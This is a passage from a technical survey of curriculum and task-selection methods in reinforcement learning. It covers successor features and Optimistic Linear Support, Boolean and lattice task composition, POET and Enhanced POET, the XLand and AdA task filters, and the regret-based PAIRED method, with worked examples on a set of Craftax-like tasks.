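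The best achievable value on a candidate task isn't known in advance, so the method computes an optimistic estimate, which is the highest value any skill could have on that task without beating the best result on a task the agent has already mastered. The method then sets the candidate's priority from the difference between this estimate and the best known value.

Suppose an agent has trained separately on collecting wood and collecting stone. Its wood skill collects 10 pieces of wood and 2 stones per episode, and its stone skill collects 2 pieces of wood and 10 stones. No skill can collect more than 10 of either, or it would have beaten one of these two on its own task.

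| Skills in the library | Candidate weights (wood, stone) | Best known value | Highest possible value | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wood, stone | (0.9, 0.1) | 9.2 | 10 | 0.8 |
| Wood, stone | (0.5, 0.5) | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| Wood, stone, mixed | (0.75, 0.25) | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Wood, stone, mixed | (0.25, 0.75) | 8 | 9 | 1 |

The agent trains on (0.5, 0.5) and learns a mixed skill that collects 8 pieces of wood and 8 stones. This moves the bends to (0.75, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.75), where the mixed skill ties with a specialist. Because the mixed skill is the best one for (0.5, 0.5), no skill can collect more than 16 items in total, so a skill could be worth at most 9 at (0.75, 0.25), by collecting 10 pieces of wood and 6 stones. If the agent trains at both bends and finds nothing worth more than 8, the library holds a best skill for every weighting. Two of the five training runs produced no new skill,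 but the agent needed them to confirm that the library was complete.

The algorithm measures the gap against the best single skill, although the combined policy is at least as good and often better. It can therefore make the agent practise a task that its combined skills already solve. Alegre and colleagues found an extreme case in a small game where the agent steers a submarine and must weigh a treasure's value against the time needed to reach it. After three rounds of training, generalised policy improvement over three skills reproduced every optimal skill in the game.

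The experiments compared Optimistic Linear Support with a baseline that always trains on the task where the known skills score lowest. In the submarine game, the baseline learned nothing new once it had solved the task whose best achievable score was lowest, because further training couldn't raise that score. A low score is therefore poor evidence of a missing skill when some tasks have lower achievable scores than others. On a version of the four-room problem, the baseline was ahead for the first five rounds and then stopped improving, while Optimistic Linear Support kept improving. On a robot arm, Optimistic Linear Support reached its final level after five rounds, and neither the baseline nor random choice had matched it after fifteen.

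The theory makes the strong assumption that the agent can learn an optimal or nearly optimal policy for whichever task the algorithm picks. The gap measures how much the agent might gain on a task, without accounting for whether the agent can learn it.

### AND, OR and NOT

Weighted sums are a clumsy way to ask for a blue square. If the features are "blue" and "square", the weights (1, 1) pay 2 for a blue square, but they also pay 1 for a blue circle, and the agent may settle for a circle that is closer. Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman (2020), in *A Boolean Task Algebra For Reinforcement Learning*, defined logical operations on tasks instead. In their setting, an episode ends when the agent reaches any of a set of goals, and a task specifies which goals pay a high reward and which pay a low one. For two tasks A and B:

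- A OR B pays the larger of the two rewards at each goal.
- A AND B pays the smaller.
- NOT A pays the high reward plus the low reward, minus what A pays, which swaps the two.

An ordinary value function doesn't hold enough information to combine skills in the same way, because it reflects only the most convenient goal. If a blue circle is nearer than a blue square, for example, the value function for "collect blue objects" has no information about how to get the square. Nangue Tasse and colleagues therefore had the agent learn an extended value function, which stores a separate value for each goal and heavily penalizes ending the episode at any other goal. They proved that if the world is deterministic and the tasks differ only in the rewards at the goals, applying the same operations to the extended value functions gives the optimal value function for the combined task.

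They tested this in a video game with six objects: a square and a circle in each of blue, beige and purple. The agent saw only the screen image. It trained on two tasks, collecting blue objects and collecting squares. Without further training, it could collect objects that were blue or square, objects that were both, and objects that were one but not the other.

Two base tasks of this kind can be combined into 16 tasks, but six objects allow 2⁶ = 64. The other 48 are new in the strict sense. "Collect purple circles" is one of them, because no expression in "blue" and "square" separates a purple circle from a beige one. If the agent also learns to collect purple objects, each object has a different pattern of answers to "blue?", "purple?" and "square?", and the agent can express all 64 tasks. The number of base tasks needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of goals, so six are enough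 for 40 goals, whereas a method that can use only OR needs 40.

### Deciding whether to reuse or to learn

These results leave it to a person to write down the right expression. In 2022, Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman, in *Generalisation in Lifelong Reinforcement Learning through Logical Composition*, had the agent find the expression itself and decide from the result whether it needed a new skill. Nangue Tasse (2024), in *Towards Lifelong Reinforcement Learning Through Temporal Logics and Zero-Shot Composition*, a doctoral thesis, sets out the procedure:

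1. The agent attempts the new task and records a 1 for each goal that pays the high reward and a 0 for each goal that doesn't.
2. It takes the patterns of 1s and 0s for its stored tasks and builds a logical expression that comes as close as possible to the new pattern.
3. If the expression reproduces the pattern exactly, the agent combines its stored skills accordingly and learns nothing new.
4. Otherwise it learns a new skill, using the combined skills as a head start, and adds the result to its library.

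In a deterministic world, if the logical expression matches the new task, the error in the combined value function is at most ε, the error already present in the stored skills. If it doesn't match, the error can be larger by up to the difference between the high and low rewards. The error can be small even for a task very different from every stored one, as long as some logical expression describes it, whereas Barreto and colleagues' bound is small only when the new task is close to one the agent has learned. The agent ends up storing at least as many skills as the base-2 logarithm of the number of goals, rounded up, and at most one skill per goal.

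Nangue Tasse's first experiments used a room with 15 kinds of object (boxes, balls and keys in five colours), which gives 32,768 possible tasks. After training on four well-chosen base tasks, the agent correctly recognised that it could already solve three test tasks, and it performed best from the start. In another experiment, the agent had learned only to pick up keys and objects of certain colours, including yellow, and was tested on picking up a yellow box. These skills could not distinguish a yellow box from a yellow ball, so the agent detected a mismatch and learned a new skill. It still beat an agent that started from scratch because it already knew to head for yellow objects. Each comparison used only four runs.

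The largest test used a grid of four rooms with 40 goals, which allowed about a trillion tasks, and one move in ten went in a random direction. Nangue Tasse gave the agent 50 tasks in a row under three conditions. In the best case, the six base tasks came first. In the worst case, the agent began with 40 single-goal tasks and had to store a skill for each, because it could not build any of them from the others. When the tasks were drawn at random, the agent learned almost as fast as in the best case, so a few random tasks cover this family nearly as well as carefully chosen ones.

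The agent has to reach a goal to learn whether it gives reward, so the procedure can't classify a task whose goals the agent has never reached.

### How much of the novelty is real

A more recent result makes the trillion tasks look less impressive. In *A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra*, Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof (2026) showed that in a deterministic world, the part of an extended value function that concerns one goal can take only two forms, one for tasks where that goal gives the high reward and one for tasks where it gives the low reward. The agent can learn both forms from two tasks, one where every goal gives the high reward and one where every goal gives the low reward. It can then assemble the value function for any other task by choosing one form for each goal, so the logarithmic set of base tasks is redundant. In experiments on grids,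 the object-collecting game and a continuous control problem, learning extra base tasks did not improve final performance.

So an agent that can reach each of the 40 goals has nothing left to learn in this family. The trillion tasks differ only in which of those goals they reward, and a curriculum that counted them as different would overstate the diversity of its training.

When actions have random effects, the reverse can happen. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof constructed worlds in which every non-empty set of wanted goals has a different best action, so the number of distinct policies grows exponentially with the number of goals. Suppose one action leads to goal 1 in 80% of attempts and otherwise to a worthless spot, while another leads to goal 1 or goal 2 with equal chance. If the task is to reach either goal, the second action always succeeds. But an agent that values each goal separately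 gives the first action 0.8 and the second 0.5, and picks the first. So "reach either goal" is still a new task for this agent, even though it has mastered "reach goal 1" and "reach goal 2".

The practical effect of this depends on the amount of randomness. Nangue Tasse and colleagues reported in 2020 that their combined policies were still optimal or very close to it when they relaxed the assumptions about determinism and rewards. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof varied the chance of a random move from 0 to 50% in a world with 16 goals. Combined policies stayed close to optimal when the chance was low and fell further behind as it rose, with the original method declining faster than theirs.

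In *Composition and Zero-Shot Transfer with Lattice Structures in Reinforcement Learning*, Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman (2025) extended the approach to rewards that are neither high nor low. They used lattices, structures in which any two elements can be combined with AND and OR, but in which NOT need not behave as it does in ordinary logic. With rewards between 0 and 1, for example, NOT turns a reward of 0.7 into 0.3, so combining a task with its own negation using AND gives a reward of 0.3 at that goal instead of 0. The agent again learns a value for every goal, which they now call a world value function, and they proved that it can solve combined tasks with no further learning. They tested this in a video game and on continuous control tasks.

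The meaning of NOT now depends on the lowest and highest possible rewards, which the designer sets. In their example of a robot that packs a bin, the negation of "pack or unpack all the red objects" is "pack half the red objects" under one choice of bounds and "pack or unpack all the blue objects" under another. So changing the bounds can change whether a task counts as covered, even if the agent's abilities stay the same.

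### Assumptions that open-ended tasks break

All these methods require an action to have the same effects in every task. Curricula for walking robots don't meet this requirement because they vary the terrain. Successor features learned on flat ground don't predict what the same leg movements will do on stairs, so the agent can't work out in advance how its skills will perform there.

The methods based on weights also need a good list of features. Alegre and colleagues assume that the agent can observe the features at every step. Barreto and colleagues showed that an agent can learn them from data, but their agent needed the first 20 tasks to learn them and collected no reward during that time. If a designer instead gives every goal its own feature, any two single-goal tasks are the same distance apart (√2), so collecting a second kind of wood appears as new as defeating a dragon.

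The logical methods only work for tasks that end at a goal. AND, OR and NOT can't express order, and much of what an agent does in a game like Craftax is a sequence of steps. Nangue Tasse's thesis adds order with skill machines, which run one combined skill until a condition holds and then move to the next. Skill machines need a formal specification of the task, which a description in ordinary language doesn't provide.

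### Tasks whose elements interact

Some designers test an agent on something new by withholding a combination of elements from its training. Miconi, McKee, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking agents for zero-shot generalization to qualitatively novel tasks*, did this in a small grid world. Zombies chase and hurt the agent, and "angels" wander and kill zombies. The agent can use a "killer block" once, either to kill a creature or to break down a door. In training, the agent met each of these elements, and some of them together, but never zombies, angels and killer blocks in the same task.

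An agent that can deal with each element separately can handle a new combination with its existing habits, so leaving a combination out of training does not by itself make the test task hard. Miconi and colleagues therefore required that success depend on how all the elements interact. In their test task, the agent is in the open with several zombies and a single killer block, near two closed rooms, one containing a cow and the other angels. Killing a zombie with the block leaves the agent unarmed against the rest. The best move is to break open the angels' room and let the angels kill the zombies.

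Each episode gave the agent three imagined attempts before one real attempt of 30 steps. The imagined attempts took place in a copy of the real simulator during training and in a learned world model during the final test. After 1,000 episodes on ten hand-made tasks, Miconi and colleagues periodically generated 100 random tasks and ran 50 copies of each. A task's score was the average reward on the last attempt minus the average reward on the first, scaled down when results varied widely between copies. The best new tasks replaced the lowest-scoring tenth of the training set.

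This score resembles learning progress, but it measures improvement within one episode rather than over weeks of training, and it favours tasks where planning ahead helps. It does not measure novelty. The test task is novel only because of the rule about which elements could appear together, and the designers had to know the elements in advance to write that rule.

As training went on, the agent's reward fell on its first imagined attempt at the withheld task and rose on the real attempt. To check that the imagined attempts caused the improvement, Miconi and colleagues changed the reward that the trained agent saw in them when an angel killed a zombie, then counted how often it opened the angels' door in the real attempt.

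| Imagined reward when an angel kills a zombie | Share of real attempts in which the agent opened the angels' door |
|---|---|
| 2 (the true value) | 0.86 |
| 0 | 0.61 |
| −4 | 0.25 |

The agent clearly used what it had imagined. Freeing the angels still protects the agent from being hurt, which helps explain the 0.61 at zero reward. The 0.25 at −4 suggests some of the behaviour was habit. These figures come from imagined attempts in the exact simulator, and the agent did worse with its own world model. Its total reward also levelled off well below the maximum of 8. The evidence comes from one test task, so it can't show how often withheld combinations are hard in general.

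### Is task D new?

Task D is to collect wood and then place a table. The agent collects wood in 95% of attempts. Suppose it can also place a table in 90% of attempts when it is already holding wood. If the two parts don't interact, doing one after the other should succeed in about 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855 of attempts. The agent's actual success rate on D is 0.85, so D is not new by the standard that Miconi and colleagues apply. The same calculation for B gives a probability of 0.95⁵, or 0.77, for five successes in a row at collecting wood, which is close to the agent's 0.75.

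Generalised policy improvement gives a different result because it scores each action as if the agent would then follow a single known skill for the rest of the episode. If the agent is far from any tree, the wood skill never places a table and the table skill never fetches wood, so every action has a value of zero and the agent has no reason to move towards the tree. D therefore counts as new under this rule, even though the agent has mastered both halves. A skill machine would solve D at once by running the wood skill until the agent holds wood and then switching to the table skill. Curriculum designers therefore have to decide which ways of combining skills count as covering a task. Compound tasks like D also appear in the tests of OMNI, the interestingness filter.

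C is new under any of these rules because it contains a step that no known skill performs. E, which the agent has never done, and F, which it can never do reliably, are also new. Optimistic Linear Support would drop F after one full training run, when the best value turned out to be 0.5, but it would also train for a full run on E and assume that the agent succeeds. None of the rules estimates whether practice on C would help the agent learn something else later, which Pappalardo and colleagues tried to estimate with a language model.

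## Admitting tasks that are new and of moderate difficulty, from 2019

Successor features and logical composition stop working when the terrain changes from one task to the next. Researchers in evolutionary computation instead tested agents directly on each new task. A program generates many candidate tasks at random, discards those that current agents find too easy or too hard, and gives priority to those that differ most from earlier tasks. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) built such a system, *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, from two older ideas, novelty search and the minimal criterion.

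### Novelty search and the minimal criterion

An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions, such as neural networks that steer a robot, and repeatedly copies the best ones with small random changes. The best are usually those that get closest to the goal, which can mislead the search. In a maze, a robot that stops in a dead end just across a wall from the exit is very close to the goal, but its descendants may never leave it.

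Novelty search, developed by Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, ignores the goal. It selects candidates whose behaviour differs most from the behaviours in an archive of earlier candidates. The novelty of a candidate x is its average distance to its k nearest neighbours in the archive:

novelty(x) = (d(x, x₁) + … + d(x, x_k)) / k

Only the nearest neighbours count, so a candidate surrounded by near-copies scores low even if it is far from the rest of the archive. Wang and colleagues explain that the steps on the way to a good solution often don't resemble that solution and nobody knows them in advance, so it is useful to keep whatever is different. Lehman and Stanley first demonstrated the method on deceptive mazes and two-legged walking.

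Novelty search varies the solutions but leaves the environment fixed. In 2017, Jonathan Brant and Stanley let the problems evolve as well, and replaced the score with a pass-or-fail test called a minimal criterion. In their experiment, a maze could reproduce only if at least one robot solved it, and a robot could reproduce only if it solved at least one maze. The mazes grew more complex without any archive or distance measure.

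This method has two weaknesses. Once some robot solves a maze, nothing pushes the robots to solve it better. The method also throws out any maze that is slightly too hard for every current robot, even if a robot could learn to solve it after a short period of training. POET trains an agent on every task it keeps, and it accepts tasks that no agent can solve yet.

### The POET loop

The agents in POET control a simulated two-legged walker on a two-dimensional obstacle course with stumps, gaps, stairs and rough ground. A short list of numbers, such as the minimum and maximum stump height, describes each course. The walker scores points for moving forward, loses a few for tilting its body or straining its motors, and loses 100 if it falls. A course counts as solved when the walker reaches the end with a score of at least 230.

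POET starts with flat ground and one untrained agent. From then on, every course has its own agent, and the system repeats these steps, some of them only at intervals:

1. It finds the courses whose agents score 200 or more, which generally means that the agent can reach the end. These courses may reproduce.
2. It copies randomly chosen parents and changes some of their numbers by a fixed amount (0.2 for stump height and 0.4 for gap width) to make 512 new courses. Each gets a copy of its parent's agent.
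3. It runs the copied agent on the new course and keeps the course only if the score is between 50 and 300.
4. It ranks the remaining courses by novelty, measured as the average distance between a course's list of numbers and the lists of its five nearest neighbours. The neighbours can be current courses or any that POET admitted earlier.
5. It tests the other agents on each new course, gives the course the agent that does best, and checks the limits of 50 and 300 again. It admits courses up to a quota, and removes the oldest ones if the population is full.
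6. It trains every agent on its own course.
7. It tests every agent on the other agents' courses, both as it is and after one step of training there. If a visiting agent beats the resident one, a copy of the visitor takes over.

*Co-optimising Robot Morphology and Controller in a Simulated Open-Ended Environment* (2021), which used POET to evolve robots' bodies along with their controllers, treats the thresholds in steps 1 and 3 as separate minimal criteria, one for reproduction and one for difficulty. The lower limit of 50 admits courses on which the agent gets part of the way and then fails. The upper limit of 300 is well above the 230 that counts as a solution, so POET can also admit a course that an agent already solves.

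Wang and colleagues give conflicting rules for which courses POET admits first when too many pass. In their description of the algorithm, the most novel courses come first, but in their description of the experiments, those with the lowest scores do. The first rule favours variety and the second favours difficulty, so they could lead to quite different curricula.

### What POET solved

In the main experiment, each of three runs kept 20 active courses and took about ten days on 256 processor cores. Wang and colleagues graded the resulting courses by how many of three conditions they met: stumps at least 2.4 high, gaps at least 6 wide, and roughness of at least 4.5. These thresholds are 1.2, 2 and 4.5 times the values in a standard benchmark for the same walker. Courses that met one condition were "challenging", those that met two were "very challenging", and those that met all three were "extremely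 challenging". POET created and solved courses of all three grades in every run.

In separate tests, they trained new agents directly on three simpler courses that POET had solved, using the same learning algorithm. One course had gaps, one had rough ground and one had stumps. The best scores in five attempts were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6, respectively. The agents learned to walk up to a difficult obstacle and stop, which avoids the penalty for falling.

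A second comparison used a curriculum that started on flat ground and raised the obstacles step by step towards the target course. It had as many training steps as POET spent on the target and its ancestors. It often solved the challenging courses but fell short on the two harder grades.

Moving agents between courses proved essential. When Wang and colleagues turned off this transfer, POET solved no extremely challenging courses. Each run with transfer made about 19,000 attempts to replace a resident agent, and roughly half succeeded. In one case, an agent on flat ground had learned to shuffle along with its knees bent. When POET made a copy of the course with small stumps, the agent on the copy had to learn to stand up and jump. After 1,175 iterations, this upright agent moved back to the flat course and replaced the kneeling one. With 3,000 iterations of training, the upright walk reached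 a score of 349, compared with 309 for the kneeling walk.

*Transfer Dynamics in Emergent Evolutionary Curricula* (2022), which studies POET and the related system PINSKY, points out that another benefit of testing every agent on every course is finding behaviours that adapt easily to several environments.

The comparisons with other training methods are biased towards POET, because every target was a course that POET had already solved. They don't show how POET would do on difficult courses that someone else chose. The value of novelty is also untested, because Wang and colleagues ran a version without transfer but none without the novelty ranking. The difficulty limits and transfer may account for most of POET's success.

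### Describing a task by how agents rank on it

POET's first novelty measure compared the numbers that describe each course. Every new kind of environment needed a new measure, and the measure could detect only differences its designers had thought of, such as taller stumps or wider gaps. Two courses could also have very different numbers and still require the same behaviour.

Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2020), in *Enhanced POET*, replaced the numbers with a record of how all the agents perform. They argued that a course poses a new kind of challenge if it puts the agents in a new order. The method has four steps:

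1. Run every agent, current and archived, on the course.
2. Clip the scores to a lower and an upper bound, so that differences among agents that fail outright, or among agents that have mastered the course, don't count.
3. Replace each score with its rank among the agents, scaled so that the worst agent gets −0.5 and the best gets 0.5.
4. Calculate the Euclidean distance between this list of ranks and the lists for other courses. Novelty is again the average distance to the five nearest.

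The table shows invented scores for five agents on three courses. The example clips scores to between 50 and 300 and gives tied agents the average of their ranks.

| Agent | Flat ground | Rank value | Gentle hills | Rank value | Stumps | Rank value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 340 | 0.375 | 290 | 0.5 | −60 | −0.375 |
| 2 | 310 | 0.375 | 270 | 0.25 | 20 | −0.375 |
| 3 | 280 | 0 | 230 | 0 | 90 | 0 |
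| 4 | 240 | −0.25 | 180 | −0.25 | 160 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 200 | −0.5 | 150 | −0.5 | 210 | 0.5 |

Agent 5 might walk with a leg raised, which wastes energy on flat ground but clears stumps. The distance between flat ground and gentle hills is √(0.125² + 0.125²), or 0.18. Between flat ground and stumps it is √(0.75² + 0.75² + 0.5² + 1²), or 1.54, which is close to the maximum of 1.58 for five agents. If the agents rank the same on all five nearest courses in the archive as on flat ground, the hills have a novelty of 0.18 and the stumps 1.54, so the stumps come first.

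The measure doesn't use information about stumps or gaps, so it could work in any environment where several agents can be scored. But it compares only the agents' ranks, so if every agent did much worse on a second stump course but finished in the same order, without any new ties, the two courses would count as identical. Only the limits in step 3 of the loop account for difficulty. The measure also depends on having varied agents, because if they all walk in nearly the same way, small accidental differences decide their order. Later methods don't need a population because they ask a language model whether a task is interestingly new.

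### Counting the tasks a system creates and solves

On the original courses, the new measure produced the same variety and difficulty as the old one but needed 82.4% more computation. Wang and colleagues considered this a modest increase, since they had designed the old measure for exactly these courses. A stricter rule for transfer, under which a visiting agent has to beat the resident's best five recent scores, offset some of the added computation. It cut computation to 79.7% of the original, and the share of successful replacements fell from about 50% to 22%, which suggests that many of the earlier ones had been lucky.

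The new measure allowed a richer way to generate terrain. In Enhanced POET, a small neural network takes a horizontal position and returns the ground height there. Mutations add nodes and connections to the network, so courses that begin flat or sloping can become intricate. This terrain has no list of stump heights to compare, so the old novelty measure has no obvious equivalent for it.

Wang and colleagues measured progress by counting the novel environments that the system had created and solved. A course counts if it is neither too easy nor too hard when tested against every agent the run has produced so far, and if the system later solves it. Across five runs of each version, the original POET's count levelled off after about 20,000 iterations, while Enhanced POET's was still rising at 60,000, though a little more slowly after 30,000 because harder courses took longer to solve. Wang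 and colleagues attribute the original's plateau to its obstacle types, which allow only a limited number of different courses. Enhanced POET changed the terrain, the novelty measure and the transfer rule together, but the earlier result supports this explanation, because the new measure alone did not produce more varied courses.

A rising count shows that the system keeps finding courses that its earlier agents have not mastered but that it can learn to solve. If the count flattens, the system has stopped either finding new courses or solving them. The count depends on the system's own thresholds, however. A wider band of admissible scores could make it rise faster without any agent learning more, so counts from two systems are comparable only if both use the same thresholds. The count also doesn't distinguish a course that requires a new skill from one that requires a small adjustment to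 an old skill, and it doesn't measure whether anybody wants the skills.

The count also doesn't measure the ability of any single agent. Wang and colleagues tested the agents from one run on the first 80 courses it created and solved. Agents did poorly on courses much newer than their own, and they also had limited success on older ones. No agent could solve all or most of the courses, so the run had produced a collection of specialists.

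They also repeated the test of direct training with 15 target courses from five runs. Five courses came from the first tenth of a run, five from the middle and five from the last tenth, and each had the lowest initial score in its part of the run. They trained agents with two learning algorithms, both directly and through a curriculum that raised the terrain from flat to full height in steps of 2%. They made five attempts at each combination of course, algorithm and training method, for a total of 300 training runs. These methods could solve the early courses, but they fell well behind on the middle ones and could not solve the late ones.

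Each control got as much computation as POET had used on the target, its ancestors and the transfers into them. This total leaves out the training that visiting agents had received on other branches, so the budgets were less equal than they look. The result still shows that a varied set of tasks can lead a learning algorithm to solutions it can't reach alone, but it doesn't show how much of the variety was necessary.

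### Filtering a vast space of games

Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, trained a single agent, instead of a collection of specialists, for a much larger family of tasks. Their environment, XLand, contains three-dimensional worlds with ramps, platforms and movable objects. A task combines a world, a goal for each player and the behaviour of the other players. A goal might be to hold a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one. The agent earns a reward of 1 for every step at which its goal is satisfied, up to 900 in an episode.

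A filter tests each randomly generated task before training. The agent and a control policy that acts at random each play ten episodes. The agent trains on the task only if all three of these conditions hold:

1. The agent rarely gets a high score.
2. The agent usually beats the control by some margin.
3. The control's average score is low.

In an example from Stooke and colleagues, the control must average a reward of less than 5, and the agent must beat it by more than 2 in all ten episodes without ever exceeding 450. The filter would then choose tasks on which the agent always earns something but never more than half of the maximum. This is possible because rewards span a long scale; a task that the agent either solves or fails can't meet both conditions on the agent.

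Stooke and colleagues adjusted the thresholds during training by using a population of agents, each with its own thresholds. When one agent did at least as well as another across the whole range of validation tasks, and better on part of it, the weaker agent received the stronger one's weights and a copy of its thresholds with small random changes. Stooke and colleagues also suggested comparing the agent with an earlier version of itself instead of a random policy, which would make the second condition a test of learning progress.

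Variety comes from the generator, since the filter has no novelty measure. The generator spreads its games evenly across measures that the designers chose, such as how competitive a game is and how many ways there are to satisfy its goal. The worlds come from a process much like POET's, in which an agent learns to find an object while the worlds mutate. A mutated world enters training if the agent earns a reward in at least one but fewer than half of 100 episodes, and leaves when this is no longer true.

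Removing the filter lowered performance more than any other change. Stooke and colleagues measured the normalised score that an agent reached or exceeded on 90% of test tasks after 20 billion training steps. Without the filter, this score fell by about 65%. Removing the evolving population lowered it by about 20%, and also replacing the specialised network architecture lowered it by about another 30%. The final agent earned some reward on 95% of the test tasks, and the rest were impossible even for people. As training progressed, the filter selected more competitive games against stronger opponents, although none of its conditions involves either.

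### Filtering compared with replay

Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, extended XLand with hidden rules. If a yellow sphere touches a black cube, for example, both may vanish and a purple cube may appear. Their agent, AdA, gets several trials at each task (up to six in training) and keeps its memory between them, so it can experiment in the first trial and use what it learned in later ones. The researchers generated a pool of 25 billion tasks in advance and compared three ways of choosing from it.

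The first was uniform sampling. The second was a version of the XLand filter, with a control policy that does nothing at all. Both policies play ten single-trial episodes, and the agent trains on the task if

- at most five of its scores reach 40% of the trial's length
- at least one of its scores beats the control's best score by 1% of the trial's length, or at least three fall below the control's worst score by that much
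- its best and worst scores differ by at least 1% of the trial's length.

A fourth condition limits the control's score, but the listed threshold is 1.1 times the length of the trial. Even a policy that earns a reward at every step would pass, so the condition seems to be switched off.

The third method adapted Prioritized Level Replay, which keeps an archive of the tasks with the most estimated room for improvement. AdA's archive held 1,000 tasks. The system usually drew a new random task and scored it by the agent's estimated error. If the new task scored higher than the lowest-scoring task in the archive, it replaced that task. The rest of the time, the agent trained on a task from the archive. Bauer and colleagues used only the error from the last trial, because errors in earlier trials may just mean that the agent is experimenting.

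Both the filter and replay strongly outperformed uniform sampling, and replay did better than the filter, particularly when the agent had many trials. The filter tests each candidate for ten episodes, and replay tests each for one. For a given amount of computation, the filter was slightly ahead early in training, perhaps because testing candidates more thoroughly led to better choices, but replay overtook it. With both methods, the selected tasks grew more complex as the agent improved. These comparisons used one training run per method, which Bauer and colleagues justified by noting that repeated runs of AdA differed little.

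### The six tasks under these filters

The table gives the probability that each of the six tasks passes two of these tests. The first is the XLand test for worlds, which requires 1 to 49 successes in 100 attempts. The second is AdA's filter with ten attempts, assuming that a success scores more than 40% of the trial's length and that failing or doing nothing scores zero.

| Task | Current success rate | Passes the XLand world test | Passes AdA's filter |
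|---|---|---|---|
| A. Collect wood | 0.95 | 0% | 0% |
| B. Collect five pieces of wood | 0.75 | 0% | 8% |
| C. Make a stone pickaxe | 0.15 | 100% | 80% |
| D. Collect wood, then place a table | 0.85 | 0% | 1% |
| E. Find a diamond | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| F. Guess a hidden coin flip | 0.50 | 46% | 62% |

Both tests favour C, and neither can admit E. AdA's filter rejects C one time in five, when the agent fails all ten attempts. Both tests exclude B because it is too easy, not because it is a variation on A. At the agent's earlier success rate of 0.60, AdA's filter would have admitted B 37% of the time.

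The coin flip often gets through because both tests check for an intermediate success rate, not for improvement. The original XLand filter would catch it. That filter's control acts at random and guesses a coin as well as the trained agent does, so the agent would beat it in only about a quarter of paired attempts. AdA's control never guesses, so it always fails. The original filter has a different problem with C, where the agent beats the control in 15% of attempts and the result depends on the threshold. Requiring the agent to win all ten attempts would reject C, while requiring it to win at least a tenth would usually accept C.

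Ranking the agents doesn't help with F either. Luck decides the order on a coin flip, and scaling the ranks to the full range from −0.5 to 0.5 makes the differences look large. With five agents in a random order, the typical distance from another course is about 1.1, against a maximum of 1.58, so the coin flip would look quite novel. POET avoids most of this noise because it stores each course's random seed and can reproduce the course exactly.

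### Where the gains levelled off

The original POET stopped finding new courses because its terrain generator ran out of variety. In XLand, the network itself seems to have partly limited progress. Stooke and colleagues trained five generations of agents, each of which began by imitating the previous generation's best agent. They kept training the fourth generation alongside the fifth, and the fifth overtook it with the same additional training. So a fresh network could learn more from the same kind of filtered tasks than one that had already trained on them for a long time.

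AdA's main agent was still improving after about five weeks of training on 64 specialised processors, including one week for a smaller agent that it first imitated. Other experiments show that the size and variety of the task pool matter, as well as how tasks are chosen from it. Bauer and colleagues compared a pool of 200 million tasks with the pool of 25 billion, using the filter on both. Agents trained on the larger pool did better on unfamiliar tasks, and the difference was greater for the larger of two networks.

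They also tested a pool in which every task took place in the same empty room, varying where the objects started to keep the number of tasks the same. In this pool, the agent performed worse when its Transformer, the part of the network that serves as its memory, grew beyond 42 million parameters. With 4,000 different worlds, the agent kept improving up to at least 75 million parameters, the largest size tested. The agents in the two pools had learned from different teachers at the start, so the pool may not explain the whole difference.

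The generator also determines which skills the agent gets to practise. In one of the hand-made test tasks, the player has to use one object as a tool to move another. Human players could solve it, but AdA could not. Such situations are extremely rare in XLand.

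## Choosing tasks with the most room for improvement, from 2020

A low score on a new task can mean that the agent has a lot to learn from it, or that the task is impossible. POET and XLand dealt with this by keeping only tasks on which the agent scored within set limits. Other methods estimate regret, which is the best return achievable on a task minus the current agent's return. An impossible task has zero regret because no agent could do better on it. Nobody knows the best achievable return on a new task, so these methods have to estimate it.

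### From defeating the agent to regret

In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) studied environments that the designer leaves partly open, such as a maze without fixed walls. During training, a program fills in the open part to suit the agent's current ability. They named this problem unsupervised environment design.

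One obvious method is to train a second neural network, the generator, to build mazes on which the agent gets the lowest possible return. The generator soon learns to wall off the goal, so the agent always fails and learns nothing. In another test, the generator could push on the joints of a simulated hopping robot. Dennis and colleagues first limited its force to a tenth of the robot's own strength, then raised the limit to full strength over 300 rounds of training. At full force, the generator drove the robot's return to zero for the rest of the run.

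Their alternative was PAIRED, short for Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design. It trains three networks: the protagonist, which is the agent the designer cares about, a second agent called the antagonist, and the generator. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The generator builds a task. In a maze, it places the agent, the goal and then the blocks, one at a time.
2. Both agents attempt the task several times.
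3. PAIRED estimates the regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. The generator and the antagonist receive this estimate as their reward, and the protagonist receives its negative.

The generator gains only when the antagonist does better than the protagonist, so it gains nothing from an unreachable goal, where both agents get no reward. If quick solutions earn higher returns, the antagonist earns most on easy tasks, so the generator does best with the easiest task that the protagonist still fails. Once the protagonist masters that task, the generator has to find a harder one.

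### What the guarantee covers

Dennis and colleagues analysed PAIRED as a game. They proved that at a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing only its own behaviour, the protagonist follows a minimax regret policy. This policy makes the protagonist's largest regret on any task as small as possible. The proof assumes that the antagonist and the generator, acting together, exploit the protagonist's weaknesses as well as any pair could. Without this assumption, they could prove only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist on every task, which is a weak guarantee if the antagonist performs poorly.

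A minimax regret policy succeeds at every task where success is possible, provided that

- every success pays more than every failure
- the gap between the worst success and the best failure is larger than the spread of returns within either group
- some single policy succeeds at every task where success is possible.

The condition on the gap matters when slow successes have low returns. Suppose successes return between 0.1 and 1 and failures return 0. A policy that gives up on a task whose best return is 0.1 has a regret of only 0.1 on that task, so a minimax-regret policy may fail it in order to solve another task faster. The last condition fails when the agent can't observe something it needs to know, which later proved to be a serious problem. The theorem also doesn't show that training reaches an equilibrium, and networks that learn against each other often don't.

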